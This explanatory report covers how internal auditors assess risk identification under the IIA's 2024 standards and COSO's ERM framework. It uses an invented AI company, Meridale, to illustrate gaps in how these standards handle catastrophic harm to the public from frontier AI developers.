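# How internal auditors assess risk identification under the IIA standards and COSO guidance, and how well this fits frontier AI developers

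## What internal auditors judge when they examine risk identification

Internal auditors independently check, for an organization's board, how the organization governs itself, manages its risks and runs its controls. The internal audit function consists of these auditors, who may be staff or contractors. Its leader, the chief audit executive, answers to the board for their conclusions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial services and the public sector.

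Auditors check risk identification, the process by which an organization finds and describes its risks before rating or treating them. Every later step in risk management depends on it, because a risk that nobody has written down won't be assigned an owner, budgeted for or reported to the board.

Internal auditors give assurance, which is a conclusion based on evidence and stated criteria, given to the people who must rely on it. Criteria are the requirements or benchmarks that auditors compare with what people actually do. Suppose company policy requires every product team to report new risks each quarter, but three of eleven teams have reported nothing for six months. The policy is the criterion, and the auditor documents the gap between it and the observed condition as a finding.

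Auditors also do advisory work, in which they give no assurance. For example, they might comment on a draft risk policy or run a workshop to help managers identify risks. They agree the terms with whoever requests the work.

### How internal audit differs from external audit and risk management

Internal auditors examine far more than a company's accounts, and they write their reports for its board. External auditors are outside accounting firms that examine a company's financial statements and give shareholders and lenders an opinion on them, usually because the law requires it. A company can also hire an outside firm to do its internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's worldwide association, applies the same rules to employees and contractors in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

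People can confuse internal audit with the risk department because both deal with risks, but the risk department is part of management. It usually coordinates enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of managing risk across a whole organization in connection with its strategy and objectives. According to *Internal Audit's Role in ERM*, a university textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, risk staff identify, assess and prioritize the risks, while internal auditors review whether the methods for doing so are adequate.

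The IIA sets out this division in its Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers who run the business, own its risks and operate the controls. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers, and the third is internal audit, which is independent of management. The IIA published the model in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", dropped the word "defense" in 2020 and replaced the 2020 paper on July 8, 2026 (the date on its *Statements of Position* page). The structure has not changed. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Doug Mims, 2026) describes the second line as close enough to operations to support them and separate enough to spot patterns or emerging risks.

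Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, objects that the second line now includes almost anyone. The IIA named six examples of second-line functions in 2013, including risk management, security and compliance, but names none in 2026. Marks points out that an information security team both operates controls and advises others on theirs, so it seems to sit in two lines. His complaint is fair, but it matters less for an audit of risk identification, which depends on the boundary between internal audit and all of management, and that boundary has not changed.

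Internal audit reports to the board partly because managers compile the list of risks, and a serious omission reflects badly on them. Auditors who depended on those managers for their jobs and budgets would have good reason not to report the omission. The IIA's examples of interference include late or withheld information, budgets too small for the work and pressure to suppress or change findings. To guard against interference, the IIA has the board authorize the hiring and removal of the chief audit executive, approve the internal audit budget and meet the chief audit executive without senior management present. Most chief audit executives also report to someone in management for everyday administration, ideally the chief executive. This can go wrong, as in the IIA's example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which reports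 to the same person.

### The IIA, COSO and the force of their texts

The IIA is a nonprofit body founded in 1941. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an issue of its newsletter for directors, puts its membership at more than 265,000. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) began in 1985, by its own account, as the sponsor of a national commission on fraudulent financial reporting chaired by James Treadway. Five American associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors backed COSO, including the IIA. COSO published its current enterprise risk management framework in 2017.

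The IIA's standards govern how auditors plan their work, gather evidence, reach conclusions and report them. Auditors still need a description of good risk management to compare the company's practices with. COSO's framework can provide one, as can a law, the company's own policy or another published framework.

Neither the IIA standards nor COSO's framework is law in itself. The IIA says on its *Global Internal Audit Standards* web page that it expects all internal audit functions to conform, but it also accepts that not every organization has to have one. Its *Global Public Policy Position Paper* urges its national institutes to work for adoption of the standards by governments, which suggests that the standards don't already bind everyone. COSO describes itself as a voluntary private-sector organization, and a company may use its framework, adapt it or ignore it.

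Some governments require their own bodies to follow the IIA's standards. Since April 1, 2025, the UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 009* (2025) has required departments and their arm's-length bodies to have an internal audit service that meets the standards. A Texas statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Government Code* (2024), sets a similar rule for state agencies but refers to the standards by an older name. A company and the firm it hires can also make the standards binding by contract.

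A private company's internal auditors are usually bound to the IIA standards by the internal audit charter, the document in which the board sets out the audit function's authority and role. The IIA requires the charter to include a commitment to the standards, so a board that approves one binds its own auditors. A chief audit executive who cannot meet a requirement may depart from it, but must document the reason, the alternative and its effect, and tell those concerned. If a law prohibits conformance with one part of the standards, the rest still applies. By default, no regulator enforces any of this, and a company that breaks its own charter mostly answers to its board.

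### Three questions about one company

When a board asks whether the company is managing its risks well, it is asking several questions at once. Meridale, a company invented for this example along with all its figures, trains large AI models and sells access to them. One of Meridale's objectives is to keep its service running, and it rents nearly all of its computing from a single data center.

The auditor tests whether Meridale finds its risks by looking for the data center in the risk register, the company's recorded list of identified risks, with owners, ratings and responses. (COSO calls this list a risk inventory.) The data center is listed. The auditor can also check whether the causes of past incidents were on the register before the incidents happened. Meridale had 14 outages in two years. Twelve had causes that were already on the register, and two came from a small software supplier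 that nobody had listed.

Auditors also judge whether the process identifies emerging risks, which are new or changing risks that people do not yet understand well enough to rate with confidence. For example, in March a hospital group starts using Meridale's model to sort emergency calls. Nothing about the data center has changed, but an hour's outage might now delay an ambulance. Meridale's January risk register was accurate when it was written, but the April register will include this new risk only if someone at Meridale has the job of asking what customers do with the product.

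Internal auditors judge whether a company keeps to the risk it agreed to accept. Meridale's board has set a risk appetite, the types and amount of risk the company is willing to accept in pursuing its objectives. It will accept short interruptions to the service, but not long ones, in order to release quickly. An auditor can't measure downtime against "short", so the board has also set a risk tolerance, the acceptable range of variation around a particular objective. It allows no more than four hours of downtime a quarter. In the second quarter the service is down for nine hours, but managers ship the next release on schedule and do not tell the board.

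A company can pass any of these tests while failing the others. Meridale knew all about its data center and exceeded the downtime limit anyway. If the outage had lasted three hours, Meridale would have stayed within the limit but still missed the hospitals. With only one overall grade, the board could not see which tests the company had failed. The failures also need largely different fixes. Asking more people about suppliers, for example, will not stop managers from shipping a release they should have held.

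The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) compares the current definitions with those of 2017, when the glossary defined risk appetite only as a "level" of risk and had no entry for risk tolerance. The newer wording suits Meridale better because a board may accept a lot of one type of risk and almost none of another, which a single level cannot express.

### Auditing the process and writing the list

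The auditors assess Meridale's risks to decide what to audit, but they don't draw up the company's list of risks for it, even though that might seem quicker. They can also use a few risks to test how the company collects them. If three engineers, unprompted, all mention a danger that the register lacks, something is wrong with the way the company collects risks, and the auditor should find out what. Nobody may have asked the engineers, or they may have reported the danger and a manager removed it.

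The auditor judges how management collects risks by looking at who contributes to the risk register, what information they have, how often they revisit it and what happens to the suggestions they reject. Management remains responsible for finding the risks, partly because its engineers know the business far better than any auditor, and partly because auditors who write the register this year would be auditing their own work next year. The IIA ruled that out in its 2020 paper on the Three Lines Model, which states that internal audit declines to give assurance on anything it is, or has recently been, responsible for.

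In practice, 34% of chief audit executives in the IIA's North American survey were also responsible for enterprise risk management in 2025 (IIA, 2026). The IIA permits this dual role if the charter records it and someone else, such as an outside provider reporting independently to the board, provides assurance on that area. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must cover the area for a further 12 months after it ends. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) reports that the July 2026 statement on enterprise risk management also allows auditors to advise on risk identification, for example by running a workshop, provided they do not own the risks. The same source expresses doubt that safeguards resolve every concern about self-review. Protecht sells software to risk departments and has some stake in who does the work, but the doubt is reasonable because an auditor who ran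 the workshop would be reluctant to find that it missed something.

A more basic objection to auditing the process is that a company can have an orderly process and still overlook the risk that ruins it. An auditor who checks only that the meetings took place and that everyone signed the minutes will pass such a company. So the auditor has to test the results of the process as well as how it runs. At Meridale, the two outages from the unlisted supplier were the best test available.

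### Frontier AI developers and the missing losses

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They face ordinary business risks, like Meridale's outages, but also catastrophic risk, which is the possibility of mass casualties or comparable harm, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Gomez and colleagues group catastrophic risks in the usual way: a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, give attackers advanced ways to break into computer systems, or act harmfully on its own. Weak access controls and commercial haste inside the developer can make any of these more likely.

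Developers deal with such dangers mainly through a safety framework, a published policy that states which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. Outside specialists test particular models for particular abilities. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance or over developers' compliance with their own frameworks. They propose that internal audit fill this gap.

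The standard definitions fit frontier AI developers a little awkwardly. The IIA defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organization's own objectives. Harm to people outside the company therefore belongs on the risk register if the company has made avoiding it an objective, or if the harm would lead to a lawsuit or a ban. The IIA does require auditors to take account of other stakeholders' interests, and its notes on that requirement include the public, safety, and exposure to risks with no obvious link to the company's strategy, so an auditor has grounds to raise harm to the public. But a developer whose stated objectives are all commercial could still keep a register that covers those objectives completely and hardly mentions the public.

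The larger difficulty is the lack of a loss history for catastrophic risks. Ordinary practice relies on records of past harmful events to estimate the frequency and size of future ones. An auditor can also check a bank's risk register against its past frauds, or an airline's against its incident reports. No AI model has yet caused mass casualties, so the auditor can't make that check, and a developer's clean record doesn't show whether it has identified every route to disaster or none. Developers do have near misses and laboratory results, which can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not how often it will harm people.

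In its standards, the IIA defines likelihood as the "possibility" that an event will occur, but its glossary comparison from the following month uses "probability". The difference is trivial for Meridale's outages, since 14 in two years gives a rate. But when the risk is that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, an auditor may be able to establish that this is possible, but has no record from which to calculate its probability.

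## What the internal audit standards require

The IIA's current standards took effect on January 9, 2025, replacing the 2017 edition. The older edition required internal auditors to evaluate whether a company's risk management worked, partly by checking whether the company found its significant risks. The new edition has no single equivalent requirement. It keeps parts of that duty in several places, some as requirements and some only as advice.

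Each standard in the new edition opens with its requirements, written with "must", and continues with guidance, written with "should" and "may". "Must" marks an unconditional requirement in both this edition and the 2017 one, but "should" has become weaker. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a table that pairs each clause of the old edition with its closest counterpart in the new one, shows the change. In 2017 the IIA used "should" where it expected auditors to conform unless their professional judgment justified doing otherwise. It now uses the word for practices it prefers but does not require.

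### From evaluating risk management to understanding it

The old duty was in Standard 2120. Internal auditors had to evaluate how effective the company's risk management was and help to improve it. The IIA's *Implementation Guide Standard 2120* reproduces the standard with its official interpretation, which formed part of the mandatory text. To call risk management effective, auditors had to judge that:

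- the company's objectives support its mission
- the company identifies and assesses its significant risks
- its responses to those risks fit its risk appetite
- information about risks reaches staff, management and the board in time for them to act on it.

The IIA let auditors gather the evidence over several engagements (individual audit or advisory assignments) instead of requiring one dedicated audit of risk management, but the auditors still had to reach a judgment.

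The table below matches the main earlier clauses on risk to those in the 2024 edition, using the IIA's own pairings. Clauses with ".A" in their number were extra rules for assurance work.

| What auditors had to do in 2017 | Where the IIA places it in 2024 | What they must do now |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and help improve risk management (2120) | 9.1 and 14.4 | Understand the process; decide how to follow up findings |
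| Judge whether objectives support the mission (2120) | Deleted | Nothing |
| Judge whether the company identifies and assesses significant risks (2120) | 9.1 | Consider how the company does so |
| Judge whether responses fit risk appetite (2120) | 9.1 | Consider how the company selects its controls |
| Evaluate the potential for fraud and how the company manages it (2120.A2) | 9.4 | Consider covering fraud risk in the audit plan |
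| Be alert to significant risks (1220.A3) | 4.2 and 13.2 | Weigh the company's objectives and stakeholders' interests; gather information on risks relevant to each engagement |

The main requirement is in Standard 9.1, under which the chief audit executive "must consider how the organization identifies and assesses significant risks". The stated purpose is to develop a good strategy and plan for internal audit. The executive therefore has to learn how the company finds its risks, but does not have to judge whether the company does this well or report such a judgment to the board.

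Suppose Meridale's chief audit executive reads the risk policy, interviews the head of risk, sits in on a quarterly risk meeting and writes two pages on how the register is compiled. That is enough for Standard 9.1, even if the executive leaves out the software supplier that caused two outages and was missing from the register. Standard 2120 would have required the executive to judge whether the process worked, and the outages would have been evidence against it.

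Standard 14.4 applies once auditors have a finding. They must then choose between making recommendations, asking management for an action plan and agreeing on actions with management. This preserves the second half of Standard 2120, which is about helping to improve risk management. But it does not fill the gap, because an auditor who never examines how the company identifies risks will have no finding about that process to follow up.

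In 2017 the IIA required auditors to evaluate the company's ethics programs and assess its governance of information technology. It now requires only that the audit plan "consider coverage" of these subjects, as it does with fraud.

One can argue that little has changed, because the IIA still defines internal auditing as work that evaluates and improves the effectiveness of risk management. Standard 4.2, on due professional care, also requires auditors to assess the "adequacy and effectiveness" of risk management, where the 2017 wording had them only "considering" it. However, the guidance treats this assessment as one factor to weigh when planning work, alongside cost and complexity, and it does not lead to a conclusion that a board would read.

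A better argument is that the old duty was easy to satisfy. According to the 2017 guide, an internal audit function could show that it met Standard 2120 with its charter, its audit plan, minutes of discussions and its own risk assessments. It could have assembled these documents without testing anything. But an outside reviewer could still have asked to see the judgment that the standard called for, and the current standards contain no sentence calling for that judgment that a reviewer could cite.

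The IIA has not presented this as a major change. Its *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024), which lists the significant new requirements in order, goes from Standard 8.4 to 9.2, omitting 9.1. This omission does not settle whether the change is major, because a tool meant to prepare auditors for new demands would have little reason to list a requirement that had become lighter. The tool does list Standard 4.3, which now requires professional skepticism, including looking for more evidence when information might be incomplete. An auditor therefore has a duty not to take management's word that the register is complete.

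Pressure from the profession may explain some of the softer wording. The IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024) lists, as the first major theme in comments on the draft, that the standards seemed too prescriptive. The consultancy Protiviti, in *Understanding the Global Internal Audit Standards*, notes that the IIA changed a number of "must" requirements in the draft to "should" in the final text. The IIA may also have left the duty out by accident when it reorganized the standards.

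### What the audit plan must contain

Standard 9.4, which governs the internal audit plan, contains most of what remains of the duty to evaluate. The chief audit executive must base the plan on a documented assessment of the company's strategies, objectives and risks, and must repeat that assessment at least once a year. The plan must specify services that help evaluate and improve governance, risk management and control processes, and the board must approve the plan. If the plan has no assurance engagement for a high-risk area, the executive must tell the board why.

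This gives a board a document where it can look for an audit of risk management and, if there isn't one, ask why. Standard 2120 did not offer that as directly, and a general duty to evaluate is easy to neglect when no one has set a date for doing it.

The requirement is still loose, because the IIA sets no interval for evaluating risk management and does not mention risk identification in this part of the standard. Meridale's plan might include a review of how the risk department scores the risks already on its register. That review supports the evaluation of risk management, so the plan would conform even though nobody would examine how risks get onto the register or why some are left off. The duty to explain a gap in coverage helps only if the chief audit executive has already recognized the area as high-risk.

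In its guidance under Standard 9.4, the IIA goes further and recommends that internal auditors independently review and validate the key risks that management has identified. It also says they should rely on management's information about risks only if they have concluded that the company's risk management is effective. Auditors can't honestly reach that conclusion without evaluating the process, so a chief audit executive who follows the advice does much of what Standard 2120 required. But both recommendations use "should" in its newer, weaker sense, so an internal audit function can ignore them and still conform to the standards.

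However, the IIA also accepts that an audit function with limited resources may be unable to assess every risk each year, and may then need to rely more on sources such as management's own risk assessments. This is realistic, but it means that smaller audit teams will depend more on management's list of risks and have less chance to check it.

Another weakness of validating the listed risks is that it cannot reveal unlisted ones, however much time the auditors have. Suppose Meridale's register holds 60 risks, of which managers rank 12 as key (these figures are also invented). The auditors check the description, rating and owner of each of the 12 and find everything in order. This check cannot find the missing software supplier, because it is not among the 60 risks on the register.

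The IIA's 2017 guide suggested a method better suited to finding omissions, because it compares the company's risk register with an independent assessment. Auditors could research developments in the industry, carry out their own risk assessment and then perform an independent "gap analysis" of whether the company was identifying its significant risks adequately. The guide said only that auditors "may" do this, so its advice had less force than the 2024 standards. Auditors working under the 2024 standards can use both methods, and probably should.

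### Harm to people outside the company

Under Standard 9.1, the chief audit executive must understand how the company identifies and manages risks in four key areas:

- the reliability and integrity of financial and operational information
- the effectiveness and efficiency of operations and programs
- the safeguarding of assets
- compliance with laws and regulations.

The list does not include harm to the public. The IIA introduces it with the word "includes", so the chief audit executive may add to it but does not have to. At a frontier AI developer, the executive could meet the requirement by examining how the company finds risks to its accounts, computing, intellectual property and legal position, without examining how it finds ways a model might help kill people.

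The area of compliance is also narrower than it was. In 2017 auditors had to evaluate risks to compliance with "laws, regulations, policies, procedures, and contracts", but Standard 9.1 now lists only laws and regulations. This matters for AI developers because a safety framework, which governs the company's worst risks, is a company policy. Where no law obliges the developer to follow its framework, a breach falls outside the four areas as written. An auditor can still cover it indirectly through Standard 9.4, which requires auditors to consider including the company's compliance program in the audit plan, because the IIA's glossary defines compliance to include company policies.

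The IIA also deleted the test of whether a company's objectives support its mission, and gave no reason in the mapping. The loss is small for most companies. It would matter more if Meridale's mission were to develop AI that is safe for everyone, while its objectives for the year were revenue, reliable service and two new models. Public safety could then be missing from its risk register. An auditor working under Standard 2120 would have had to ask why no objective supported the mission.

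The main text supporting the opposite view is the IIA's purpose statement for the profession, which lists the ways internal auditing strengthens an organization. One is the organization's "ability to serve the public interest", and the IIA defines the public interest broadly enough to cover the well-being of a whole society. Read alone, the purpose statement would put danger to the public near the center of an auditor's work.

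Two things weaken that reading. The purpose statement is in the only one of the standards' five parts that contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot breach it. The IIA also expects auditors to benefit the public by building trust through assurance on efficient operations, reliable reporting, compliance with the law, the protection of assets and an ethical culture. The first four are the same areas listed in Standard 9.1. The IIA seems to assume that a well-run company is good for society. That is reasonable for a bank or a grocery chain, but a well-run AI developer with reliable accounts could still release a dangerous model.

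Two requirements give better support to an auditor who wants to include harm to outsiders. Standard 4.2 requires auditors to weigh the interests of other stakeholders, and the audit plan must consider "other high-risk areas". Both still let the chief audit executive decide whether to include such harm, so a board that wants this work done would be wise to write it into the charter or ask for it in the plan.

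### The warning about missed risks

In the 2017 edition, Standard 1220.A3 required auditors to be alert to significant risks, but it also stated that assurance procedures alone, even when performed with due care, "do not guarantee that all significant risks will be identified".

The new edition drops that sentence. The IIA matches it to a line under Principle 4, which says auditors "are not expected to be infallible". The old edition already had a separate line about infallibility, which the IIA matches to the same passage, so the new edition keeps only the less informative of the two statements.

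The 2017 warning was about the limits of auditing itself. A team could do everything correctly and still miss a significant risk because nobody they interviewed had thought of it and no document mentioned it. Directors who read a favorable report need to know this, especially at a frontier AI developer, where some of the ways a new model could cause harm may be unknown to everyone at the company.

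An auditor can still put the warning back into a report. The IIA still lets auditors provide either limited or reasonable assurance, depending on how much work they have done, and they can state what their procedures could not have detected. In its 2017 guide, the IIA told audit functions to manage their own risk of giving "false assurance". Meridale's auditors might report that the company's process captured the causes of 12 of its 14 outages, and add that this result gives very little information about dangers that have never caused an outage.

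### How outsiders check conformance

An internal audit function must undergo an external quality assessment at least once every five years. Independent assessors judge whether the function follows the standards, and since 2025 at least one of them must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. The chief audit executive must give the board the results and plans to correct any deficiencies. Between external assessments, the function assesses itself and reports to the board at least once a year.

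External assessors examine the auditors' work, not the company's risk register. They rely on documents, and the IIA's examples of evidence of conformance with Standard 9.1 include interview notes, board minutes and evidence that someone reviewed the risk appetite statement. An assessor may ask for more, but an internal audit function with all of these documents is likely to pass on Standard 9.1 even if no one has tested how the company finds its risks. A board should therefore not treat a good external assessment as evidence that the register is complete.

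Five years between external assessments is also a long time in this industry. If Meridale releases a new model every six months, it will release about ten in that time. The assessors might find that the audit function planned carefully, but that the company has since changed so much that the plans no longer fit it.

Assessors also have some room for leniency, because an internal audit function can now document an alternative to a requirement. According to the IIA, a function that failed a single requirement under the 2017 edition could not conform with the standard containing it. The new rule is fairer to small teams but relies more on the assessor's judgment.

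### Topical Requirements

Since 2025 the IIA has also been issuing Topical Requirements, which are mandatory like the standards. Each sets a minimum baseline for auditing a single subject, such as cybersecurity. It gives auditors criteria that the standards do not supply for judging how a company governs, manages and controls risks in that area.

Each one becomes binding 12 months after the IIA issues it. The Professional Services Firms Group (2026) gives the dates for the first four in a white paper on the Swiss internal audit institute's website. As of early December 2026, the requirements on cybersecurity (since February 5) and third parties, such as suppliers (since September 15), are in force. The one on organizational behavior becomes binding on December 15, and auditors have until April 30, 2027 to prepare for the one on organizational resilience.

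According to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?*, a requirement applies when the auditors' risk assessment leads them to include its subject in an assurance engagement, when the subject comes up during an engagement, or when somebody requests an engagement on it. Auditors therefore do not have to audit all four subjects, but when a requirement applies, they must consider every item in it and document their reasons for leaving any out. They can work from another framework if they show that it covers the same material. The requirements are optional for advisory work.

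External assessors review these documents too. Katleen Seeuws and Pam Stroebel Powers, who work on standards at the IIA, explain in *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* (2025) that assessors will look for a risk-based decision and a sound explanation, and will not expect auditors to apply every item in every engagement.

At Meridale, the third-party requirement should improve the audit of suppliers. It would give the auditors a baseline for asking how the company chooses and monitors the firms it depends on, and a good answer might have revealed the missing software supplier. But the requirement applies only after someone has recognized suppliers as a risk worth auditing. Topical Requirements therefore do much less to help auditors identify new subjects to audit. In March 2026 slides titled *IPPF Update*, Seeuws reminded auditors that the requirements are no substitute for a risk assessment.

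No Topical Requirement covers AI, and the IIA has not announced one. The slides show consultations planned for 2026 on corruption, talent management and fraud. The IIA has since released a draft on corruption, the *Anti-Corruption Topical Requirement* (2026), and its *Public Consultation* page shows no drafts currently open for comment.

The omission is deliberate. Seeuws and Stroebel Powers write that the IIA chooses subjects partly for their maturity. Cybersecurity qualifies because it has well-established practices. People do not yet agree on how to govern and control AI, so for now the IIA prefers to offer guidance and training. This is sensible, because a mandatory baseline written too early could entrench weak practices, and auditors might treat the minimum as sufficient. However, it leaves auditors with the firmest criteria for the risks that companies already understand best, and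 none for the risks that set frontier AI developers apart.

Many auditors are assessing AI without a baseline. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. Most of these functions are presumably at companies that use AI rather than train it, and their questions will be about matters such as errors and privacy. To examine how Meridale looks for dangerous abilities in its models, its auditors would have to take their criteria from outside the IIA's texts.

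## Using the COSO framework as audit criteria

COSO's enterprise risk management framework is an obvious source of criteria for judging how a company finds its risks. The accounting firm PwC wrote it mainly for managers and boards, so auditors have to turn its general principles into tests.

COSO expects people to judge companies by these principles. *Creating and Protecting Value* (Anderson and Frigo, 2020), which COSO commissioned, suggests using them as a reference to check whether a company's risk processes are complete.

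### Five components and twenty principles

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) divides the subject into five components, each with its own principles. The table shortens the wording.

| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance and culture | 1. The board oversees risk<br>2. Operating structures<br>3. Desired culture<br>4. Commitment to core values<br>5. Capable people |
| Strategy and objective-setting | 6. Business context<br>7. Risk appetite<br>8. Alternative strategies<br>9. Business objectives |
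| Performance | 10. Identifies risk<br>11. Assesses severity<br>12. Prioritizes risks<br>13. Responds to risks<br>14. Portfolio view of all risks together |
| Review and revision | 15. Substantial change<br>16. Reviews risk and performance<br>17. Improves risk management |
| Information, communication and reporting | 18. Information and technology<br>19. Communicates risk information<br>20. Reports on risk, culture and performance |

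Principle 10 covers risk identification directly. But COSO ties every risk to a company's strategy and objectives, so a company that chooses its strategy carelessly or sets vague objectives will have trouble with Principle 10 as well. An auditor therefore needs to look at Principles 6, 8 and 9 first.

### Context, strategy and objectives

Under Principle 6, a company considers how its business context might affect its risk profile, the overall picture of the risks it faces. This context includes both internal and external conditions. COSO's *Compendium of Examples* (2018) illustrates this with an invented university that faces external pressures such as government funding and foreign competitors, and internal pressures such as keeping skilled staff. Meridale's context would include how customers use its model, what rivals release and which laws apply to it. An auditor can test Principle 6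 by choosing a recent change, such as the hospital group's use of Meridale's model to sort emergency calls, which began in March, and asking who examined the change's effects.

Under Principle 8, managers compare the risks of alternative strategies before they choose one. Suppose Meridale is deciding whether to sell access to its next model or publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run and modify it. Meridale could withdraw access later, but it could never recall published weights. If managers consult the risk staff only after deciding to publish, the risk register may list the danger of rivals copying the model but omit this loss of control. The auditor can check whether the papers the board received compare the risks of both options.

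COSO also warns that a strategy may succeed and still damage the company's mission or values. In COSO's view, companies have mostly managed the risks to a strategy they had already chosen, but the worst losses of value come from the strategy's own consequences or its poor fit with the mission. Anderson and Frigo give the example of a company that wants steady long-term growth but pays its staff short-term cash bonuses, which can do harm even when the bonus scheme works as designed.

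Under Principle 9, a company considers risk while it sets objectives at each level of the business. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), COSO's latest paper on enterprise risk management, reports a clear view from interviews with practitioners that risk management is only as effective as the strategy and objective-setting behind it. If a strategy is vague, or nobody tracks its parts over time, risk staff have no reliable basis for their work.

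The university in COSO's examples deals with this by writing down the assumptions behind its objectives, such as growth in student numbers, alongside the risks. COSO says this helps an organization notice changes soon enough. Meridale could likewise write down that its plan to release two models this year assumes its tests would reveal a dangerous ability before release. Someone could then be made responsible for that assumption, and an auditor could ask what evidence supports it.

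### Principle 10 and the risk inventory

Under COSO's Principle 10, an organization identifies risk that affects the performance of its strategy and business objectives. It usually records these risks in a risk inventory, also called a risk register. A company may sort the inventory into categories, which makes it easier to notice when one is nearly empty. COSO stresses that enterprise risk management involves more than this list, because a company must also act on the risks it lists.

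COSO names several ways to find risks. In workshops, people from different teams pool what they know. Interviews suit people who would stay quiet in front of their manager. In process analysis, staff chart the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. Companies can also watch key indicators (measurements that may show a risk is changing), track data on past events, or use software to look for patterns in large datasets.

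These methods find different risks. Meridale's outage records revealed the unlisted software supplier only after it had caused an outage. If engineers had charted every step between a customer's request and the model's answer, they would probably have found the supplier earlier. An auditor should therefore be wary of a company that relies on only one method, especially if that method is tracking past events.

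Ready-made lists can help people start identifying risks. The State of Tennessee's *Sample Risk List* offers risk descriptions as a prompt and warns that they are not complete. It tells organizations to build their own inventory and later confirm that the entries still apply. Checking the entries removes outdated risks but doesn't add missing ones. A team that starts from someone else's list may also fail to look for risks beyond it.

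COSO advises companies to describe each risk precisely and to keep it separate from its causes and effects. It suggests a standard form that states a possible occurrence and its impact on a particular objective. Suppose one entry on Meridale's register is the single word "biosecurity". A better entry would be "the possibility that a user gets past the model's safeguards and obtains working instructions for producing a pathogen, and the impact on our objective of releasing no model that helps people make weapons." Weak safeguards would be a cause of this risk, and bad publicity would be an effect. With the longer entry, managers can agree on who should own the risk, and an auditor can tell whether it has happened.

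However, the standard form includes a place for an objective, so an employee who notices a danger that threatens no stated objective will struggle to complete the sentence.

COSO's 2004 framework treated "event identification" as a separate component. Managers looked for events that could affect the company's objectives, considered how one event might lead to another, and separated the harmful ones (risks) from the helpful ones (opportunities). In 2017 COSO made identification one of twenty principles and broadened "risk" to cover both good and bad effects. Many companies have kept the narrower meaning. *The State of Risk Oversight* (2025), a yearly survey by the AICPA (an American accountants' association) and North Carolina State University's ERM Initiative, found that 34% of 273 organizations defined risk only as threats, while 63% included opportunities.

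For an auditor, the stronger link to strategy matters more than the new definition. Anderson and Frigo say the 2004 edition already linked risk to strategy and the 2017 edition made the link much more explicit. The current edition gives an auditor firmer grounds to object when a company looks for risks only after it has settled its plans. The older advice to trace how events lead to one another is still useful, because a stolen model and a weak safeguard are more dangerous together than separately.

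### From a principle to a test

Principle 10 as written is almost impossible to fail, since any company with a risk register has identified some risk. So the auditor needs narrower statements that the evidence could contradict. The table shows five such statements that an auditor might write for Meridale, with invented results.

| Statement | Evidence | Result at Meridale |
|---|---|---|
| Every objective has an owner who reviewed its risks in the past quarter | The strategy and dated review notes, matched objective by objective | Unmet: two of nine objectives had no review |
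| Every team that builds, tests, runs or sells the models contributes risks | Written submissions, workshop attendance, and interviews with people who did not take part | Unmet: the sales team has never contributed |
| Each entry names a possible event and the objective it would affect | A sample of entries, which someone from another team tries to interpret | Unmet: six of 20 entries were too vague, including "biosecurity" |
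| Managers record every suggestion they reject, with a reason | Dangers raised in engineers' messages and incident reviews, traced to the register or a record of rejection | Met: the auditor traced all 15 |
| The register listed the causes of incidents before they happened | Incident reports compared with earlier versions of the register | Unmet: two of 14 outages had unlisted causes |

The result for the sales team is probably the most useful. Salespeople knew that a hospital group had bought access, but nobody had asked them about risks. The auditor can therefore recommend a specific change, which would be hard if the only finding were that Meridale "partly follows Principle 10".

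COSO did not write these statements, and a manager who fails one could fairly object that COSO does not require, for example, a record of rejected suggestions. The auditor should therefore settle the statements with management before testing and cite them as the criteria in any finding, using Principle 10 to explain why they matter. The auditor also needs to agree in advance on how many failures are acceptable. A board might accept a pass on 12 of 14 outages, but an auditor who sets the pass mark after seeing the result can decide whether the company passes.

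Only the last statement tests the results of the process, and only for kinds of harm that have already occurred. COSO itself claims only that following the principles can give managers and the board a "reasonable expectation" that the organization understands its risks and tries to manage them. An auditor who finds every statement met should not promise the board more than that.

### Where harm to the public fits

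COSO defines risk as the possibility that events will occur and affect a company's strategy and business objectives. As with the IIA's definition, harm to the public therefore enters the risk register only indirectly, when the company has an objective to avoid it, when causing it would break a law the company means to obey, or when it would damage the company's reputation.

Law and reputation don't reliably turn harm to the public into a loss for the company. Lawmakers may not have foreseen a new danger, and a company loses no reputation over harm that nobody traces to its model. A company also can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose one accident would kill 500 people, another would kill 500,000, and either would bankrupt Meridale. If managers rate risks by their cost to the company, both accidents get the same rating. They would rate the larger accident as worse only if preventing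 deaths were an objective in itself.

So a great deal depends on the company's stated mission. Suppose again that Meridale's mission is AI that is safe for everyone, but its objectives for the year leave out safety. The IIA has dropped its test of whether objectives support the mission, but COSO's framework still includes one, because COSO counts a strategy that doesn't fit the mission as a source of risk. An auditor using COSO's framework can report that no objective supports a central part of the mission, and that the company therefore has no systematic way to find threats to that part.

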